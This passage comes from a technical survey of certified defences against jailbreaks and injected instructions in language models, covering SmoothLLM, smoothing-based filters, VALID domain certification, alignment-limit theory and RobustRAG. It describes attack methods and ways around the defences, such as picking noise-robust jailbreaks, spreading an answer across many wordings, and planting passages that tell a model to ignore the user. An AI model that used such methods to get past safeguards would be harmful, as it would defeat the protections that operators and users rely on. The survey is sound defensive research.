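| 10% | 0.2 | 6 | 28 | 34.2% |

Longer messages don't increase the certified radius. For a fixed share of tokens kept, k/N, ρ is at most (1 − k/N)^r, and this upper bound gives the same four radii at any message length.

The wrong inequality doesn't fully explain the reported numbers either. Cheng and colleagues drew 100,000 masked copies and used a 99.9% confidence level, so even if every copy led to the same verdict, the lower limit on p_A would be 0.99993. With that value and 70% retention, the printed theorem gives a radius of at most 7, again at any length, so the reported average of 14.6 must have some other cause. Only the original version of the paper, from February 2026, appears to be available, and it contains no correction.

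The error does not affect the attack experiments, in which GCG's success rate fell from 84.2% to 1.2%, but this result is empirical and not a guarantee.

### Edit distance and meaning

Even a correct radius measures only the number of changed tokens, which is a poor guide to how much the meaning has changed. "Explain how to poison a guest" becomes harmless when "welcome" replaces "poison", but a filter certified at radius 1 around the harmful prompt has to flag the harmless one too. "What could I slip into a visitor's dinner to make them seriously ill?" keeps the harmful purpose but shares almost no words with the original, so a radius of two or three tokens doesn't cover it.

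Chen and colleagues estimate how large a radius should be. Let K be the smallest number of tokens whose removal makes a request harmless. If the harm depends on an action and a target, K is 2. An attacker with K edits can remove the harm altogether, so a filter that judges meaning correctly must change its verdict within K edits, and its true radius is at most K − 1. By their own annotation, K − 1 averages 2.12 on the 50 AdvBench requests, so the certified radius of 2.02 is close to the upper limit.

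Masking noise has the same limit. It hides all K tokens with probability β^K, and a correct filter doesn't flag what remains, so the clean score is at most 1 − β^K. Substituting this into the masking bound gives a guaranteed score of at most β^d − β^K after d edits, which is positive only when d < K, whatever the noise level. Repeating the request raises the limit because an attacker then has to remove every copy of the harmful words. When Chen and colleagues wrote each request five times, the average radius for Llama-3-8B with random replacement at β = 0.25 rose from 1.06 to 6.62.

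A certified radius above the ceiling suggests that the filter is flagging harmless prompts. When the noise was masking and GPT-4o repaired the masked prompts, the average radius rose to 2.76. Chen and colleagues explain that GPT-4o can reconstruct a harmful-looking request from context even after the words that made it harmful are gone. The filter then flags prompts that no longer ask for anything harmful, which increases the radius.

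Long jailbreaks written in natural language lie far outside any of these radii. Chen and colleagues tested one that fills the prompt with worked examples of a model complying with harmful requests. They applied the noise and repair to the chat model's input, with no separate filter. Smoothing lowered Vicuna's refusal rate under this attack from 66% to 30% with masking and to 16% with random replacement. With the same defences, Vicuna refused at least 86% of requests under each of the other five attacks tested.

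Newer work tries to measure edits more finely. *Certifying Robustness Large Language Models via Discrete-Continuous Randomized Smoothing* criticises token counts for treating all replacements as equally severe. Its certificate also accounts for how far each replacement moves in embedding space, where a model represents tokens as lists of numbers. Embedding distance is an imperfect measure of meaning, though. Opposites such as "safe" and "dangerous" appear in similar contexts and often have similar embeddings, so a small movement can reverse a request. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) gives a single bound for token and pixel changes in prompts that combine text with an image.

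## SmoothLLM and guarantees that assume attacks are fragile

Adversarial suffixes found by automated search tend to be fragile. GCG makes about 256,000 queries to produce one suffix, and a few typos often make it useless. *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) builds a defence on this weakness and derives a formula for how often the defence succeeds. The formula gives far stronger numbers than the smoothing bounds for safety filters because it assumes the attack is fragile.

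### Random typing errors and a vote

SmoothLLM works with any chat model and handles each prompt in four steps:

1. It makes N copies of the prompt, often 10, and randomly changes a share q of the characters in each. The "swap" version replaces each chosen character with a random one from an alphabet of 100.
2. The model responds to every copy.
3. A judge labels each response, and the labels go to a majority vote. A tie counts as a refusal.
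4. The user receives a randomly chosen response from the winning side.

The defence doesn't detect whether a prompt contains a suffix, so it changes characters throughout each copy of the prompt. If most of the copies produce harmful responses, the user receives a harmful one.

SmoothLLM with swap noise and more than six copies of the prompt reduced GCG's success rate from 98% to below 1% on Vicuna and from 51% to below 1% on Llama 2. The success rate of PAIR, which writes fluent jailbreaks, fell less, from 82% to 47% on Vicuna and from 50% to 25% on GPT-4.

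The defence calls the model N times for each prompt, once per altered copy, and the changed characters make answers to ordinary questions worse. With 20 copies and 5% of characters changed, Vicuna's accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 77.4% to 71.9%. With 20% of characters changed, a model sometimes replied that the prompt made no sense. The judge searched for stock refusal phrases, found none in these replies, and counted them as jailbreaks.

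### The k-unstable assumption

To derive their formula, Robey and colleagues assume that the suffix is k-unstable: the jailbreak fails exactly when at least k characters of the suffix differ from the original. Let the prompt have m characters, of which m_S are the suffix, and let the noise change M of them. The number of changes that land in the suffix, X, then follows the same distribution as the number of red balls in a random handful. Leaving aside the 1% chance that a random replacement equals the old character, a single copy leads to a refusal with probability

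α = P(X ≥ k), where P(X = i) = C(m_S, i) × C(m − m_S, M − i) / C(m, M)

The vote succeeds if at least half of the N copies lead to refusals. Given the prompt, the copies are independent, so the defence success probability is

DSP = Σ C(N, t) × αᵗ × (1 − α)^(N−t), summed from t = ⌈N/2⌉ to N

If a 240-character prompt includes a 100-character suffix and the noise changes 24 characters, an average of ten changes fall in the suffix. With k = 6, α is 97.8%, and a vote over ten copies fails on about two in 100 million prompts. With k = 12, α drops to 25%, and the vote succeeds 8% of the time.

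The operator cannot determine k from an incoming prompt, since it depends on the attack string, which the attacker chooses. SmoothLLM's formula therefore covers only attackers who happen to pick a fragile string, whereas the smoothing bounds for filters assume nothing about the string beyond the number of changed tokens. Robey and colleagues call the fragility assumption a simplifying one and use the formula mainly to study how to set N and q.

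An attacker can make the formula unfavourable by shortening the suffix, without making it more robust. If the suffix has 40 characters instead of 100 and the request stays the same, only four changes land in the suffix on average, and α falls to 18% for k = 6. The "patch" version of SmoothLLM, which changes one unbroken block of characters, is weak even against the 100-character suffix. The 24-character block can start at 217 positions, but it covers at least six suffix characters from only 95 of them, so α is 44%.

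Read literally, the definition also rules out nearly every real attack. It requires every string that differs from the suffix in k or more places to fail. If an attacker finds two working suffixes of the same length that differ in at least k places, neither is k-unstable. Different suffixes for one request do exist, and *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2024) used pairs of them in a study with human evaluators. The formula requires only the weaker assumption that random changes usually break the attack.

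### Success that declines gradually

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, state that weaker condition. They call a suffix (k, ε)-unstable if the jailbreak succeeds with probability at most ε, given that the random noise has changed at least k characters of the suffix. The single-copy refusal rate then satisfies

α ≥ (1 − ε) × P(X ≥ k)

and the voting formula stays the same. (Their version also corrects a misprint. Robey and colleagues print C(M, i) where C(m_S, i) belongs, which would put α below 0.001% in the example above.)

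The reason for the change was experimental. Kumarappan and Mehrotra generated GCG and PAIR attacks for 500 harmful requests to 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna, then changed more and more characters. Success declined along a curve and levelled off above zero. For GCG on Llama 2 with swap noise, they fitted

success rate after k changes ≈ 0.292 × e^(−0.376k) + 0.013

The original SmoothLLM results already contained a hint of this. With two copies, the defence fails only if both responses are harmful. GCG still succeeded on 13.9% of requests to Vicuna in that setting, so individual noisy copies must have produced harmful responses at least that often.

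The older assumption that changed suffixes never work makes the defence look stronger than it is, and any ε above zero lowers the guarantee. Kumarappan and Mehrotra describe this assumption as overly conservative, but it is too optimistic.

They apply their method to an organisation that wants to stop at least 95% of GCG-style attacks and accepts ε = 0.05. The fitted curve falls below 5% at k = 6. With the prompt from the earlier example,

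α ≥ 0.95 × 0.978 = 0.929

They say ten copies are typically enough. Three copies would already give 98.6%, and ten give 99.998%. In this example, the result depends almost entirely on ε rather than on the number of copies.

### When voting helps the attacker

Now suppose the attack is more robust, with ε = 0.6. The bound becomes

α ≥ 0.4 × 0.978 = 0.391

The table gives the guaranteed chance that the defence succeeds.

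| Number of copies | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.9% | 39.1% |
| 10 | 99.998% | 34.5% |
| 20 | above 99.9999% | 21.9% |
| 50 | above 99.9999% | about 8% |

A majority vote amplifies whichever outcome is more likely for a single copy. Adding copies therefore makes refusal more likely when α is above one half, but when α is below one half it makes a harmful response more likely, even if the operator added them to counter an attack. Very small even numbers of copies are an exception because a tie counts as a refusal. With two copies, one refusal is enough, and the guarantee at ε = 0.6 rises to 63%.

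Values of ε this high are plausible for fluent attacks. Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested ten-copy votes with 10% noise in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*. With character noise, PAIR's success rate fell from 98% without a defence to between 72% and 78%, while GCG's fell from 95% to between 3% and 10%. A prompt rarely survives a ten-copy vote unless about half or more of its noisy copies work, so most of the PAIR prompts were probably in the range where voting barely helps the defender or makes the defence worse.

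Estimating ε from a test set is also difficult because the theorem concerns one suffix at a time, while Kumarappan and Mehrotra's curve averages over many. An average of 5% could mean that every suffix works on 5% of its noisy copies, in which case a vote stops nearly all of them. It could also mean that 5% of the suffixes work on every copy and the others on none. A vote then stops none of that 5%, and the overall failure rate stays near 5% instead of falling to 0.002%.

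Pratap and colleagues found a pattern close to this second case in a related defence that rewrites prompts. For each prompt, the votes tended to be almost all safe or almost all jailbroken. To use the theorem, an operator would therefore have to estimate ε separately for each suffix, which is possible only for suffixes already collected.

### Rewriting the copies

Ji and colleagues replaced SmoothLLM's typing errors with semantic smoothing, in which a language model rewrites each copy in one of seven ways, such as correcting its spelling, summarising it or translating it. The vote is unchanged. A small trained network can choose the rewriting method for each prompt. Rewriting damages ordinary requests less than typing errors do. On a test of following precise instructions, Vicuna scored 46.8% without a defence, 44.2% with semantic smoothing and at most 29.2% with SmoothLLM.

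The method has no certificate, and a formula that counts changed characters would not suit it, because a paraphrase can change almost every character and keep the attack's meaning. When Ji and colleagues ran attacks directly against the defended Vicuna, PAIR succeeded on 34% of requests, compared with 76% without a defence. AutoDAN, which evolves handwritten jailbreaks, succeeded on 42%, compared with 90%.

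Their study also gives some evidence that GCG suffixes carry meaning. When Vicuna paraphrased one such prompt, the suffix became an instruction to explain identity theft humorously with mathematical concepts, and the model's answer to the original prompt had been humorous and mathematical. Evaluators shown a response and two paraphrased prompts matched the response to the right prompt 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But paraphrasing reduced GCG's success on Vicuna to 12%, so the hidden instruction alone usually wasn't enough to jailbreak the model.

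Lin and colleagues combine both ideas in Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing. The defence adds random character or word errors to copies of the prompt, then has a language model rewrite each copy as normal text. If the vote favours answering, the model answers the original prompt, so the errors don't affect harmless users. If the vote favours refusal, the user receives one of the refusals.

Their theorem says that the defence succeeds with probability at least 1 − ε if the refusal rate of a single copy satisfies

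α ≥ 1/2 + √(ln(1/ε) / (2N))

Here ε is the allowed failure rate of the whole defence, whereas in the earlier bound it was the success rate of a damaged suffix. For N = 10 and ε = 0.05, α must be at least 0.887. The result follows from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent trials is likely to stray from its expected value. It would apply to any other defence that votes over independent copies.

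Lin and colleagues call the bound tight, but the exact voting formula gives the same guarantee with an α of only about 0.70. The difference grows with fewer copies. With five or fewer, the theorem requires a refusal rate above 100% to guarantee 95% success, so it cannot give that guarantee for the fast two-copy setting they also test.

They then argue that enough noise will bring α above the threshold. They assume α(q) ≥ α(0) + Lq, where the Lipschitz constant L limits how quickly the refusal rate α can change with the noise level q. This limit does not force α to rise. If an attack survives every noise level, α stays at zero, which satisfies the Lipschitz condition for any positive L but violates the assumed inequality. The voting theorem is correct, but whether a given attack meets its condition has to be measured.

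In tests, the defence did well against attacks that Lin and colleagues had generated for undefended models. The table shows attack success rates for the version in which a trained network chooses the rewriting method. Each cell gives the rate without the defence, then with it.

| Model | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 95.2% → 0% | 98% → 20% | 80% → 38% |
| Llama 2 | 49.4% → 0% | 12% → 2% | 31% → 1% |
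| Qwen2.5 | 19.4% → 1.0% | 32% → 10% | 60% → 38% |
| GPT-3.5 | not tested | 56% → 12% | 64% → 31% |

If every AutoDAN-Turbo prompt had met the theorem's condition with ten copies, the success rate on Vicuna would have been at most about 5%. The actual rate was 38%, so at least a third of the prompts did not meet the condition.

Lin and colleagues used only PAIR for the adaptive test, in which the attack runs against the defended model. Its success rate rose slightly, to 22% on Vicuna, 12% on Qwen2.5 and 16% on GPT-3.5, and stayed at 2% on Llama 2. They did not report an adaptive version of AutoDAN-Turbo, which had been the most successful attack against the defence on the first three models. Adaptive PAIR succeeded less often against erase-and-check than against Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing on those three models, and equally often on Llama 2. However, erase-and-check roughly halved Vicuna's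 accuracy on ordinary instructions, from 38.1% to 19.3%, while Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing lowered it only to 36.7%.

### Whether an estimated condition is more realistic

Kumarappan and Mehrotra argue that a condition estimated from real attacks is more useful to operators than a strict assumption that rarely holds. The worst-case guarantees support their argument, because they have small radii and are expensive to run. Many attackers reuse published prompts. An operator can collect those prompts, measure how each one responds to noise, and use the voting formula to decide how many noisy copies to run, which works better than guessing.

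The estimate doesn't carry over to other conditions, though. Kumarappan and Mehrotra fitted a second curve for the same attack and model, GCG on Llama 2, using patch noise instead, and got 0.165 × e^(−0.112k) + 0.043. Bringing the attack success rate below 5% on this curve takes 28 changed characters, but the noise in their example changes only 24, so the procedure yields no bound. They also report that PAIR's success rate declines more slowly and levels off higher, and that operators must refit the curve for each combination of model, attack and noise.

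Attackers have no reason to limit themselves to the attacks in the fitted data. The threat model excludes attackers who adapt to the noisy copies within a single use of the defence, but attackers can prepare in advance. With a copy of an open model, they can generate many working jailbreaks, randomly change characters in each, and keep the ones that still work most often. This selects directly for a high ε without access to the defender's random choices.

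Robey and colleagues tested one adaptive attack. GCG relies on gradients, which a vote over randomly altered text doesn't provide, so they ran it against a substitute for SmoothLLM that changes tokens instead of characters. The resulting suffixes worked no better against SmoothLLM than ordinary GCG suffixes. This result covers only one search method, and attacks that need no gradients can target SmoothLLM directly. When Ji and colleagues ran two such attacks against Vicuna protected by the swap version of SmoothLLM, PAIR succeeded on 48% of requests and AutoDAN on 56%.

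Attackers may not even need to adapt. Pratap and colleagues tested SmoothLLM on their 100 fluent jailbreaks, using ten copies and 10% swap noise. The attacks' average success rate across six models was 15.2%, compared with 13.3% without a defence. On Microsoft's Phi-4, it rose from 24% to 38%. They suggest that typing errors can weaken a model's tendency to refuse without changing the meaning of the request. The rise on Phi-4 could be chance, since it was the largest of 30 comparisons and they did not correct for multiple comparisons. But a defence that met the 95% target from the earlier example would have reduced the success rate to 5% or less.

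## VALID, which bounds a sentence's probability for every possible prompt

SmoothLLM's formula depends on how noise affects an attack, which the operator can't know in advance. VALID's bound needs no assumption about the prompt and holds for every prompt, including role-play, ciphers and suffixes of any length. VALID compares the model's answer with the output of a second model that never sees the prompt. However, it only limits the probability of one exact answer, and an attacker is usually satisfied with any answer that has the right content.

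### A guide model that never reads the prompt

Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, give the example of a health chatbot that refuses to help with tax fraud until the user adds an adversarial suffix. Their goal, which they call domain certification, is to prove an upper limit on the probability that an assistant answers outside its permitted subject. The operator first defines a set F of forbidden answers. F can leave out harmless off-topic text that nobody would try to extract, such as "The sky is blue" repeated three times.

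VALID (Verified Adversarial LLM Output via Iterative Dismissal) uses a large model L, which writes the answers, and a small guide model G, which its developers train only on permitted text. For a prompt x, it works as follows:

1. L samples an answer y, which has N tokens.
2. The system computes L(y | x), the probability that L gives this answer to this prompt, and G(y), the probability of the same text under G with no prompt.
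3. It releases y if L(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) × G(y).
4. Otherwise L tries again. After T failed tries, the system declines to answer.

The operator chooses k, and an answer of N tokens may be up to 2^(kN) times more probable under L than under G. The limit has to grow with length because small differences in token probability multiply. If L gives each token of a good medical answer a probability of 0.1 and G gives it 0.05, the ratio is 2 after one token and 1,024 after ten, so a fixed limit would reject long answers however relevant they were.

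The proof is short. Let M(y | x) be the probability that the whole system releases y. If y fails the test in step 3, the system never releases it, and M(y | x) is zero. If y passes, then L(y | x) is at most 2^(kN) × G(y), so a single try releases y with at most that probability. With T tries, the probability is at most T times as large:

M(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) × T × G(y), for every prompt x

The right-hand side doesn't contain x, so nothing the attacker types can change it. The bound holds even if the attacker knows both models completely.

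For example, let k = 3, N = 20 and T = 1, and suppose G gives each token of a forbidden sentence a probability of 0.01. Then

M(y | x) ≤ 2⁶⁰ × 0.01²⁰ ≈ 10⁻²²

The test blocks some obvious attacks, such as asking L to repeat a sentence word for word. In an example from Emde and colleagues, the sentence is "The cow drinks milk". The request makes L very likely to produce it, which raises the ratio of L's probability to G's, so the system rejects it. A vaguer question, such as which animal drinks milk, makes that exact sentence less likely and may get it through. An attacker who wants one particular sentence therefore needs a prompt that rarely produces it.

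### Certificates on three subjects

Emde and colleagues tested VALID on three narrow subjects, each with its own guide.

| Permitted subject | Large model L | Size of guide G | Forbidden test texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shakespeare's plays | Gemma-2-2B | 34 million parameters | film reviews, short general passages, an old Bible |
| Computer science news | Gemma-2-2B | 109 million | the same, plus articles on other subjects |
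| Medical questions | Llama-3-8B | 184 million | general-knowledge answers |

When k was set so that the system wrongly rejected 10% of permitted answers, 95% of the forbidden texts in each of the three settings had a probability bound below 10⁻¹⁰.

That number is less impressive than it looks for long texts, because a 100-token answer whose tokens each have a probability of 0.5 has a total probability of about 10⁻³⁰ even without a defence. Emde and colleagues therefore also compared each bound with the probability that L gave the text after its original, harmless prompt. In the medical setting, the median bound was lower by a factor of about 10²⁴.

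The certificate for a whole test set is the largest bound in the set, so a single forbidden answer to which G assigns a high probability can weaken the certificate. To certify 10⁻⁵ for the medical test set, the system had to reject 15% of permitted answers. Allowing more tries reduces wrong rejections. With k above 2, five tries roughly halved the rate of wrong rejections and made the bound only five times larger.

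Short answers are hard to certify because the bound multiplies fewer small factors. They can also be ambiguous. For example, "10 million people every year" could answer a question about geography or about a disease. Emde and colleagues removed such answers from the medical test and focused on answers with at least ten tokens.

VALID made L less useful on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions. L alone answered 73.4% correctly. The score fell to 66.7% with a certificate of 10⁻⁵ and to 47.7% with one of 10⁻¹⁰. With VALID, a question counted as correct only if L picked the right option (yes, no or maybe) and VALID accepted a reference answer written out in full. The scores therefore don't measure answers that the protected system wrote itself.

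Results were much worse on medical questions from the MMLU exam. The score was 37.1% with a certificate of 1, which guarantees nothing, and 14.1% with a certificate of 10⁻¹⁰. Emde and colleagues trained the guide on PubMedQA, and it gave many correct MMLU answers such low probabilities that VALID rejected them.

### Guides that start from a pretrained model

Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Improving LLM Domain Certification with Pretrained Guide Models* that a guide trained from scratch on a narrow subject learns too little about language. Their method, PRISM, starts from Llama-3.2-1B, which already has broad knowledge. Because this model also assigns high probability to off-topic text, they fine-tune it on 20,000 medical answers and 20,000 off-topic ones. One version, PRISM-GA, raises the probability of medical text and lowers that of off-topic text. The other, PRISM-BC, turns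 the guide into a classifier that gives each answer a single score.

The table shows PubMedQA accuracy under each certificate. Without a defence, the model scored 73.4% in the first study and 72.5% in the second.

| Guide | Certified at 10⁻⁵ | Certified at 10⁻¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| VALID, reported by Emde and colleagues | 66.7% | 47.7% |
| VALID, rerun by Zhang and colleagues | 31.8% | 0.4% |
| PRISM-GA | 65.5% | 45.1% |
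| PRISM-BC | 72.4% | 72.4% |

The first two rows are for the same published guide. The most likely reason for the large difference between them is that Zhang and colleagues used different forbidden texts, which included ChatGPT conversations. One plausible-looking text among them would force a lower k and cause more rejections everywhere. If so, a certificate for a test set depends heavily on how the test set was chosen.

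PRISM also did better than VALID on material unlike its training data. On a collection of real chatbot conversations, VALID could not reach any bound below 1 without rejecting more than half of the permitted medical answers. PRISM-GA and PRISM-BC reached such a bound while rejecting fewer than 20%. Zhang and colleagues then disguised arithmetic problems as medical stories. The F1 detection score, where 1 is perfect, was 0.48 for VALID, 0.97 for PRISM-GA and 1 for PRISM-BC.

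PRISM-BC has strong results but gives a weaker kind of guarantee. The bound for each sentence remains valid if G(y) is replaced with any positive score that ignores the prompt. But a classifier's scores for all possible texts can add up to anything, whereas a language model's probabilities add up to 1. This matters for bounding the chance that the model gives any harmful answer at all, rather than a particular one.

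### From one sentence to every harmful sentence

An operator wants to limit the probability that the answer falls in F, which requires adding up the bounds for all the sentences in F. Emde and colleagues write that this sum is intractable, because the number of forbidden sentences grows exponentially with length and nobody can describe the set precisely. Instead, they certify the worst sentence in a finite test set. This leaves out every forbidden sentence outside the test set and doesn't add up the bounds for those in it.

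The sum has a simple form for answers of a fixed length N. If G(F) is the total probability that G gives to forbidden answers of that length, then

M(F | x) ≤ 2^(kN) × T × G(F)

VALID adapts a method from *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023), which proved a bound of this kind for a model that might reproduce a copyrighted work. That paper compares the model with a "safe" model trained without access to the work. It allows a factor of 2^k for the whole output, so with k = 3 the total risk is at most eight times the safe model's. VALID allows 2^k for each token. With k = 3 and N = 20, the factor is 2⁶⁰, or about 10¹⁸, and the bound on total harm is vacuous unless G would produce a forbidden answer less than once in 10¹⁸ attempts. Establishing that by sampling from G would take more than 3 × 10¹⁸ answers, none of them forbidden.

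A constructed example shows the gap. Suppose a jailbreak makes L choose evenly among 10²² wordings of one harmful 20-token answer, or about 12.6 options per position. Each wording has a probability of 10⁻²² under L and, as before, 10⁻⁴⁰ under G. The limit in step 3 is 1.15 × 10⁻²², so every wording passes. The system gives a harmful answer every time, although no wording exceeds its certified bound.

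Real models usually concentrate their probability on far fewer wordings, and VALID would reject many of those as too probable. But an attacker who only wants the content could ask for unusual or random phrasing, which spreads the probability over more wordings. Emde and colleagues took their prompts from ordinary data sets, so their experiments don't show how well this attack would work.

The same gap affects their example of how an operator might choose a certificate. A service that handles ten requests per second receives about 315 million a year. If the operator can tolerate one forbidden answer from the test set per year, they suggest certifying the service at about 10⁻⁹. That bound is enough for a single sentence, which would appear at most about 0.3 times a year. But if the test set contains 1,000 sentences, their bounds could add up to 10⁻⁶, which would allow about 315 forbidden answers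 a year.

*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves that a model can satisfy the copyright bound of Vyas and colleagues and still enable verbatim copying. It also notes that the bound gives no guarantee when a user sends many prompts. VALID shares this second limit because its certificate covers one response at a time.

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) bounds total harm by comparing several general models with one another. The system picks one of the models at random, samples an answer from it, and computes the answer's probability under every model. It then releases the answer with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest of these probabilities divided by the average of all of them. After R rejected answers, it declines to answer. For any prompt and any definition of harm, the probability of a harmful output is at most R times the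 average probability for the s safest models.

With three models, s = 2 and R = 10, if two of the models answer a given prompt harmfully 0.1% of the time, the system answers it harmfully at most 1% of the time, even if the third model always gives a harmful answer. But if a jailbreak works half the time on all three, the bound is 10 × 0.5 = 5, which guarantees nothing because a probability can't exceed 1. Kalai and colleagues note that many jailbreaks transfer between models, and expect the method to be more useful against backdoors, which are hidden flaws that someone has planted in one model. The models must also give similar probabilities to the same safe answers, or the system will often decline to answer.

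### Why the method suits narrow assistants

VALID's bound for a sentence is below 1 only if the guide, G, assigns the sentence a low enough probability. With k = 3 and one try, the average probability per token under G must be below 1/8. A guide trained on medical text easily meets this condition for tax fraud advice, which uses words and phrases that are rare in the guide's training data.

A general assistant's permitted text includes chemistry homework, computer code and crime fiction. Instructions for a bomb or a computer virus share much of that vocabulary, and many of their sentences would be harmless elsewhere. A guide trained on all the permitted text would therefore assign relatively high probability to many harmful answers, so the bounds on those answers would be weak. Lowering k would tighten the bounds, but the system would reject more of the useful answers.

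VALID keeps a model on topic but doesn't ensure that its answers are correct. Emde and colleagues describe it as "shushing" a model, not aligning it, because a small guide often can't distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings. Zhang and colleagues tested this by reversing the correct answers to PubMedQA questions and having a model write convincing false explanations. They then measured how often each method ranked a true answer above a false one, which guessing would do 50% of the time. VALID scored 80%, PRISM-BC 92%, and a pretrained Llama model with no fine-tuning 84%.

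Another drawback of ignoring the prompt is that the guide gives "Once a year" the same probability whether the question is how often to file taxes, which it answers well, or how often to shower, which it answers badly. Emde and colleagues suggest training L to repeat the subject of the question in its answer.

Letting the guide write the answers itself would avoid a comparison, but small specialised models perform poorly. In a toy character-sorting task, a model of the guide's size produced valid sequences 60% to 67% of the time, compared with more than 91% for the larger model.

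### Why the prompt can overcome alignment training

A developer might hope to prove a bound for every prompt by training L itself to behave well. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, give a theoretical reason to doubt this. They treat the model's distribution over text as a mixture of a badly behaved part and a well-behaved part:

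P = α × P₋ + (1 − α) × P₊

Alignment training makes α, the weight of the bad part P₋, very small, but a prompt changes the weights. If the prompt consists of sentences that are much more likely under P₋ than under P₊, the model continues as P₋ would. Each such sentence multiplies the odds in favour of P₋ by about e^β, where β measures how easy the two parts are to tell apart.

Wolf and colleagues score behaviour from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). If P₋ scores at most γ on average, then some prompt brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε, and its length in sentences is

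(ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4) / β

Estimates from experiments with Llama models are 18 to 30 for ln(1/α) and 5 to 20 for β. With ln(1/α) = 20, β = 10 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 2.4, so a three-sentence prompt is enough even though the bad part has a weight of only two in a billion. Reducing α further helps little because the required length grows only with the logarithm of 1/α.

The proof that a long enough prompt can draw out bad behaviour assumes that the two parts stay distinguishable however long the text gets, and that P₋ behaves badly after every possible prompt. It therefore doesn't show that a prompt can draw out any behaviour a model is capable of, although people often summarise the theorem that way. If a model produces a harmful sentence one time in a billion regardless of what came before, no prompt makes harm more likely, so the assumptions must fail for that model. Real language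 models respond strongly to context, which makes the assumptions more plausible for them, but nobody has verified the assumptions exactly.

Nobody can extract P₋ from a real model either, so Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 13B to express bad behaviour and used that model as a substitute. When they prompted the ordinary chat version with the substitute's sentences, it began to behave badly after roughly three sentences, as their fitted formula predicted. A standard prompt telling the model to behave well delayed this by about one sentence. The behaviours they tested were disagreeableness and hostility to immigration, so the experiments are only indirect evidence about dangerous instructions.

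Where the assumptions hold, no bound for L alone over all prompts can be much better than the behaviour of P₋. A PAC-Bayes argument about harmful training data also supports this pessimistic conclusion. A useful bound for every prompt therefore needs a check on the output, but some checks add little. Wolf and colleagues analyse a system that samples n answers and releases the best-behaved one. The attacker's prompt only has to be ln(n)/β sentences longer, which is 0.7 of a sentence for 1,000 answers and β = 10. That system releases an answer even when all n are bad, whereas VALID can decline to answer, and G(y) does not depend on the prompt.

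## Certificates against corrupted documents and injected instructions

VALID protects an assistant from the person typing the prompt. Often that person is honest, and the hostile text is in a web page, email or file that the model reads for them. Many systems read such text through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A search component finds the passages most relevant to the user's question, often about ten, and the language model answers with those passages in its prompt.

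A hostile passage can state a false fact or tell the model to ignore the user's request. Its author can write hundreds of tokens, far more than the certificates for erase-and-check or randomized smoothing cover in practice. Two other designs offer protection that doesn't depend on the number of hostile tokens. RobustRAG's guarantee holds if only a few passages are hostile, whatever they contain. CaMeL allows any amount of hostile text and limits the actions it can cause.

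### One answer per passage

In an ordinary RAG system, all the passages share one prompt, so a single hostile passage can change how the model treats the rest. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces RobustRAG, which has the model answer the question from each passage separately, so that a hostile passage can corrupt only its own answer. RobustRAG then combines the answers.

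For multiple-choice questions, the answers go to a majority vote. Suppose the search returns ten passages. Seven lead the model to answer A, two lead it to answer B, and one leads it to answer "I don't know". An attacker now gets k′ hostile passages into the top ten, which pushes k′ genuine ones out. At worst, the lost passages all supported A and the new ones all support B. A still wins if

7 − k′ > 2 + k′

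Two hostile passages leave A ahead by 5 to 4, but three put B ahead by 5 to 4. In general, the winner is safe if its lead is more than 2k′ votes, because each hostile passage can move one vote from the winner to its rival. This holds even if the attacker knows the question, the model and the defence.

A tester who knows which passages would drop out can sometimes certify an answer against more hostile passages. Passages added to the search results push out the lowest-ranked ones, so Xiang and colleagues count only the votes of the top 10 − k′ and require a lead of more than k′. If the three lowest-ranked passages in the example are the two for B and the undecided one, A leads by 7 to 0 among the rest and still wins if three hostile passages are added. The 2k′ rule is stricter, but it also covers an attacker who can rewrite any k′ passages.

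The 2k′ rule also works in reverse. An operator who sees a live vote of 7 to 2 for A, and assumes that at most two passages are hostile, can conclude that the original search results would also have given A, though that answer could still be wrong.

### Combining written answers

Votes are harder to count when the answers are sentences, because answers with different wording, such as "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest", should count as the same answer. RobustRAG has two ways of handling this.

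Keyword aggregation counts how many of the separate answers contain each keyword. The model then writes the final answer from the question and the keywords that reach a threshold, without seeing any passages. Suppose the threshold is three and one passage is hostile. A keyword found in at least three genuine answers is always kept. If a keyword is found in exactly two, the attacker decides whether it is kept by putting it in the hostile passage's answer or leaving it out. A keyword found in fewer than two, such as the attacker's own "Fuji", is never kept. To certify a question, Xiang and colleagues run the model on every set of keywords the attacker could produce and record the worst answer. If the attacker controls more than about 15 keywords, there are too many sets to check and the certification fails.

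To choose each token, decoding aggregation runs the model on each passage separately and adds up the probabilities assigned to each candidate. Every probability is between 0 and 1, so k′ hostile passages can raise a token's total by at most k′. A token that leads by more than k′ among the genuine passages is therefore safe. For long answers, RobustRAG requires a larger lead. When no token has one, it uses the token the model would choose without any passages, which no document can influence.

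### Certified accuracy with one hostile passage

Xiang and colleagues tested RobustRAG on RealtimeQA (questions about recent news), Natural Questions (general knowledge) and a task of writing short biographies. They used ten passages from Google Search for each question. The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. The last column shows the accuracy they could prove against any single hostile passage.

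| Task and method | Ordinary RAG, no attack | RobustRAG, no attack | RobustRAG, certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, multiple choice, vote | 79% | 78% | 69% |
| RealtimeQA, short answers, keywords | 61% | 64% | 34% |
| Natural Questions, keywords | 57% | 56% | 31% |
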